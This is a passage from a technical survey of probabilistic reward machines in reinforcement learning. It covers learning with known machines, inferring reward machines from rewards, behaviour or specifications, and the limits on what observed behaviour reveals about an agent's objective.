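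Stochastic reward machines can, however, describe every reward function that the 2022 theorems require reward-deterministic PRMs to encode. If such a PRM encodes a reward function, earlier rewards give no information about later ones. All the states it can reach on the same labels must therefore have the same future reward probabilities, so one can merge them and make only the reward random. The resulting machine never has more states than the PRM, and for the office task it has three (start, carrying coffee and finished). Random transitions become useful when one reward gives information about the next, as with the coffee machine that stays broken, but Theorem 1 excludes those tasks.

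### Learning to act when the machine is known

Lin and Zhang (AAAI 2025) prove a result about how quickly an agent can learn to act well with a PRM. They assume the agent starts with the machine, on the grounds that people usually specify the rewards in practice. The agent only has to learn how the environment responds to its actions.

They measure regret, the total reward that the agent loses during learning compared with following the best policy from the beginning. For episodes of H steps, O environment states, A actions and T steps in total, Lin and Zhang prove that with high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most on the order of

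√(HOAT) + H²O²A^(3/2) + H√T.

The regret bound depends only logarithmically on Q, the number of machine states. A standard algorithm that treats the product as an ordinary decision process can guarantee regret no better than √(HQOAT). Lin and Zhang avoid the extra factor of √Q by averaging over the machine's known random moves before they estimate uncertainty, so every visit to a cell counts as data about that cell, whatever state the machine was in.

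The bound is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, if OA is at least H and T is at least H³O³A². The second condition requires many steps, about 177 million for a warehouse of 4 by 4 cells with five actions and 12-step episodes.

In experiments with 16 runs each, the algorithm had lower regret than a standard method on warehouses of 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 cells, and the difference grew with the size of the warehouse. Lin and Zhang also tested it with deterministic machines on RiverSwim, in which an agent must visit both ends of a river in order. With five positions in the river, it had little advantage over two earlier methods, but its advantage was larger with ten and fifteen. These experiments don't fill the gap in Theorem 2, because the agent doesn't have to infer the machine.

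### Machines from neural networks and language models

All the methods so far need someone to supply the labels. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a neural network to learn both the labels and the machine from raw observations and rewards. One part of the network turns each observation into probabilities over a set of symbols. Tables of numbers hold the machine's transitions and rewards. Training adjusts these tables and the symbol-predicting part together to better predict the observed rewards. The transitions are probabilistic to make this training possible, and a temperature setting can bring them closer to deterministic.

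Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks with either coordinates or images as input, using five random seeds. It generally earned more reward than recurrent neural networks, especially when the agent had to avoid certain objects. They gave the method the true number of symbols, five, but it did about equally well with 5 or 30 machine states. Their plots show rewards during training, so the plots don't establish whether the learned machine matches the true one.

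A designer can also describe the task in words. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward machine from such a description, and a vision-language model finds the labels in images. In ten runs on each of 12 tasks, 114 of the 120 machines gave the same results as one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct.

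Parac, Ziakas and colleagues used the expert-written machines for the policy tests, so the results reflect the effect of the image labels and not of errors in the generated machines. Agents succeeded in at least 95% of cases on three of the four gridworld tasks, and on the fourth they completed as many cycles as with perfect labels. In a robotics task of closing and locking a drawer and a window, agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% with correct labels.

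Their method takes the machine from the designer's description and doesn't check it against observed rewards. The machine's transitions are also deterministic, so it couldn't represent a coffee machine that fails one time in ten.

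## What a recovered machine says about what an agent optimizes

Even a perfectly recovered PRM describes the environment, not the agent. It gives the reward that would follow each history of events, whoever is acting. The 2022 algorithm can recover this reward rule, at least for the label sequences the environment can produce, because it records the rewards themselves.

People also use "the agent's reward" to mean the rewards that a finished policy receives on its usual path, which may be a small part of the full rule. It can also mean the objective that best explains the agent's choices, which an observer may have to infer without seeing any rewards. For example, a robot whose shortest route to deliver mail to the office passes the coffee machine may collect rewards for delivering coffee, although it would take the same route without them.

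### The rewards a policy meets

The 2021 preprint includes a second algorithm, which starts from a finished policy. Velasquez and colleagues run the policy for a fixed number of episodes and enter the resulting labels and rewards in an observation table. Every ending of an observed sequence becomes a column. The algorithm adds rows until each extension is compatible with one of them, and then builds a PRM from the table. It makes no queries, so it has no data on what would happen if the agent acted differently.

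Velasquez and colleagues inferred a PRM for the office task with the faulty coffee machine, using 10,000 episodes of the optimal policy with the fewest steps. The PRM showed that a delivery doesn't always earn a reward. They suggest that an operator who didn't expect this could notice it in the PRM and investigate. If every episode ended in a delivery, the standard error of the estimated success rate would be only 0.003, so the fault would be hard to miss.

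Counting rewarded and unrewarded deliveries would also reveal the fault. The PRM also shows the stage of the task at which the outcomes separate, but in this case that could mislead the operator. The construction can branch only where the rewards differ, so the branch appears at the office, although the cause is in the coffee machine.

The PRM had no transitions for decorations because the policy avoided them. This was intentional, since Velasquez and colleagues wanted to describe only the successful route. But the policy also never entered the office without coffee, so the data can't show that coffee is necessary. A rule that rewarded 90% of first visits to the office, with or without coffee, would have produced the same records.

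The algorithm also ignores the policy's actions and uses only the labels and rewards. The mail robot would yield the same PRM as a coffee robot on the same route. An operator can use the PRM to check what rewards the environment gives along that route, but not to find out why the robot takes it.

### Inferring a machine from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's choices. Topper, Velasquez and Atia, three of the six coauthors on the PRM papers, later applied it to reward machines. Their 2024 paper, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infers a deterministic reward machine from an expert's behavior without access to any rewards.

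They assume that the expert usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. If R is the true machine, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s after the label history λ is

P(a | s, λ, R) = e^(αQ(s, λ, a, R)) / Σ e^(αQ(s, λ, a′, R)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q is the best expected return the expert can get after taking the action, and α sets how reliably it picks the better option. Topper and colleagues use α = 50, so an action worth 0.1 more than another is e^5, or about 148, times as likely.

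To score a candidate machine, the method forms the product of the machine and the environment and computes its Q-values. It then multiplies the probabilities of all the actions the expert took and weights the result by a prior that favors simple machines. Under this prior, each transition has a 3/4 chance of giving no reward and a 3/5 chance of staying in the same state.

Even these small tasks have millions of possible machines, so the method searches by simulated annealing. It starts with a random machine and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It always accepts a version that scores better and sometimes accepts one that scores worse, which helps it escape local optima. Over time it proposes smaller changes and accepts fewer that lower the score. Standard Bayesian methods average many sampled reward functions, but it isn't clear what the average of several automata would be, so Topper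 and colleagues keep the single machine with the best score.

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three gridworlds. In Recharge, the expert must reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must first dry off with a towel. Coffee is the office task with a reliable coffee machine. Multi Coffee adds a second coffee machine, so that strong coffee earns 2 at the office and weak coffee earns 1. After each inference, they trained a learner on the inferred reward machine and measured the true reward it earned over 100 episodes.

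| Gridworld | Episodes of expert behavior | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Multi Coffee | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could do better than the expert because the expert's behavior was deliberately noisy, while the learner fully optimized the inferred machine.

A high reward didn't always mean that the inferred machine was correct. The machine inferred for Coffee was exactly right. In Multi Coffee, the task ends when an agent holding strong coffee steps on a decoration, but the inferred machine continues as if the agent now held weak coffee. In Recharge, the inferred machine wrongly gives a reward for recharging while wet, which the expert rarely did.

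The method also needs a lot of information in advance: how the environment responds to actions, which labels occur, how many states the true machine has and which reward values are possible. In Multi Coffee, knowing that a reward of 2 exists already strongly suggests that some deliveries are worth more than others. Topper and colleagues name the fixed number of states as a limitation and would prefer to learn it. They didn't run the one earlier method they consider comparable, because it compares every pair of candidates and would have taken weeks or months.

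Trivedi has worked on the same problem with Velasquez and four others. *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir et al., 2023) infers a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) from a set of traces from an expert policy. LTL has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula for the office task could require the agent to get coffee, later reach the office, and avoid decorations until then.

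Afzal and colleagues chose formulas because numerical rewards "lack explainability and lead to opaque learning". An operator can read a short formula and see whether it matches the intended task. But a formula is either true or false for a given run, so a single formula can't express that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee.

### What behavior leaves open

Different reward rules can lead to the same behavior. If every reward doubles, the expected return of every policy doubles, so the same policy stays optimal. An observer who sees only an optimal policy can't tell whether a delivery is worth 1 or 2.

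Rewards can also move to other stages of the task. Take the reliable coffee machine, with a reward of 1 for delivery and a discount factor of 0.9. Now suppose the agent instead gets 0.45 for picking up coffee, loses 0.05 for each uneventful step while carrying it, and gets 0.5 for delivering it. Stepping on a decoration while carrying coffee costs 0.5. If the delivery comes three steps after the pickup, the new rewards are worth

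0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.729

at the moment of the pickup. The original reward is worth 0.9³ × 1, which is also 0.729. The two totals agree for any number of steps, and both are zero if the agent ends up on a decoration. The optimal policy is therefore the same, although one rule rewards the agent for having coffee and the other only for delivering it.

The probabilities in the office PRM are just as hard to see, because the PRM is equivalent to a machine that always gives a reward of 0.9. Corazza and colleagues prove their general result by replacing each random reward with its mean, which doesn't change the expected return of any policy. The behavior of an agent that maximizes expected reward therefore doesn't show an observer that some deliveries fail.

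Choices between alternatives reveal more, but only about expected rewards. If the agent goes to the office when an equally distant canteen always gives a reward of 0.85, the expected reward at the office must be at least 0.85. The office could give 0.9 every time, or 1 with 90% probability.

Chance affects behavior when the agent can respond to the outcome. In Lin and Zhang's warehouse, a robot that waits after a failed pickup reveals that pickups can fail. In the office task, the agent learns whether the coffee was good only when the task is over, so it has nothing left to decide.

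An agent's apparent mistakes are ambiguous as well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, compares two explanations of why an agent doesn't always take the action that looks best. Economists often assume that the agent does choose the best action, but that each option carries a random bonus or penalty only the agent can see. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume instead that the agent values some randomness in its own choices. Kang proves that, with matching scales, both models predict the same behavior, so no amount of data on states and actions could tell them apart.

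### How much an observer can recover

Many machines lead to the same behavior, so an observer can at best find one of them. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) prove when this is possible in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*. They call two reward machines policy-equivalent if their optimal agents would act identically after every history the environment allows.

Their observer knows how the environment works and which label each state has. For every state and every label history up to a certain length, the observer knows the probability of each action. It can't see the rewards or the machine's states.

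The agent's behavior depends only on the environment's state and the machine's state, so if the agent acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. The algorithm uses a logic solver to search for the smallest machine that assigns different states to the two histories in every such pair. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method then finds rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

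If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u, histories of up to |S|u² steps are enough to reveal any behavior that contradicts a candidate machine. The proof runs the true machine and the candidate side by side in the environment. There are at most |S|u² combinations of an environment state and two machine states, so a longer history must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination, so it reveals the same contradiction.

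The limit is often far higher than necessary. In one test, the agent patrols four rooms in order on a 4-by-4 grid, and the machine has four states. The theorem's limit was 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough to recover the machine, apart from the names of its states.

A block-stacking test shows how little policy equivalence can reveal about the rewards. If the agent arranges the blocks in one pattern and then another, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement first, it gets 0.2 and then nothing more. After either outcome, the agent's actions no longer matter, so it acts at random and its behavior looks the same in both cases. Shehab and colleagues allowed up to four states and found more than 1,000 machines that fit. Even a three-state machine was enough, although the true one has four.

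These results assume that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is the entropy of its action probabilities multiplied by a weight. Doubling the rewards does change this agent's behavior. If the weight is 1 and the agent chooses once between a reward of 1 and nothing, it takes the reward 73% of the time. If the reward is 2, it does so 88% of the time. But if the weight doubles too, the figure returns to 73%, so the observer can learn the scale of the rewards only by knowing the weight.

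The bonus also makes the agent take every available action occasionally, so over enough episodes it will step on decorations and show what it does afterwards. The shortest-path policy in the 2021 preprint never did this. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to demonstrations from an optimal policy and includes tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

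In later work, the observer doesn't need the labels either. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the labels and the machine together from the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of environment states. The same limit of |S|u² steps applies. In one example, a warehouse robot had to go back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point without entering a danger zone. From histories of up to nine steps, the algorithm identified all three kinds of place and recovered the machine's transitions, apart from the choice of names.

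The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. On the patrol task, comparing all histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs that had to lead to different machine states, and storing them took about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduce this by checking only selected pairs. They look for two histories that lead to the same state in half of the remaining candidate machines and to different states in the other half. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the machines in which they lead to the same state are ruled out. This version needed about 292,000 pairs, 0.15 gigabytes, and roughly half the computing time.

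The method assumes that the observer can ask how the agent would act after any chosen history. It also requires the exact policy of an optimal agent and works only with finite sets of states and actions. Shehab and colleagues describe it as a first step, not yet a complete practical method.

### Starting from a specification

If a designer can state the task precisely, nobody needs to infer it from behavior. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), including Trivedi and Velasquez, call designing rewards by hand "tedious and error-prone". They propose writing a specification in a formal language and translating it into rewards automatically.

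The specifications describe behavior that never ends, such as "keep delivering coffee forever". Kazemi and colleagues focus on specifications that no finite stretch of behavior can violate. However long the robot has gone without delivering coffee, it could still start now and continue forever. They translate such a specification into a reward machine and train the agent to maximize its average reward per step, without resetting the environment.

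For this to work, the agent must always be able to recover from earlier mistakes. A simple product of environment and machine can contain states from which there is no way back, even if the environment alone has none. Kazemi and colleagues construct their machines to avoid this and prove that the agent learns an optimal policy. They also use PRMs to let a designer add a second objective. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those most likely to satisfy the specification.

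No finite run can violate such a specification, so an observer can't check it by watching the agent for a limited time. Assurance has to come from the translation and the convergence proof, and the proof covers learning in the limit, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose training stopped early.

Even when an observer knows the reward and the agent earns all of it, the agent may be optimizing something else. In the Recharge test of Topper and colleagues, the learner earned the full reward of 1.0, but the machine it optimized also rewards recharging while wet. This error didn't affect the reward earned because the best route has no water on it. If water blocked every route to the station, an agent with the true machine would go to the towel before recharging, while one with the inferred machine would have no reason to make the detour and would earn nothing for recharging wet.
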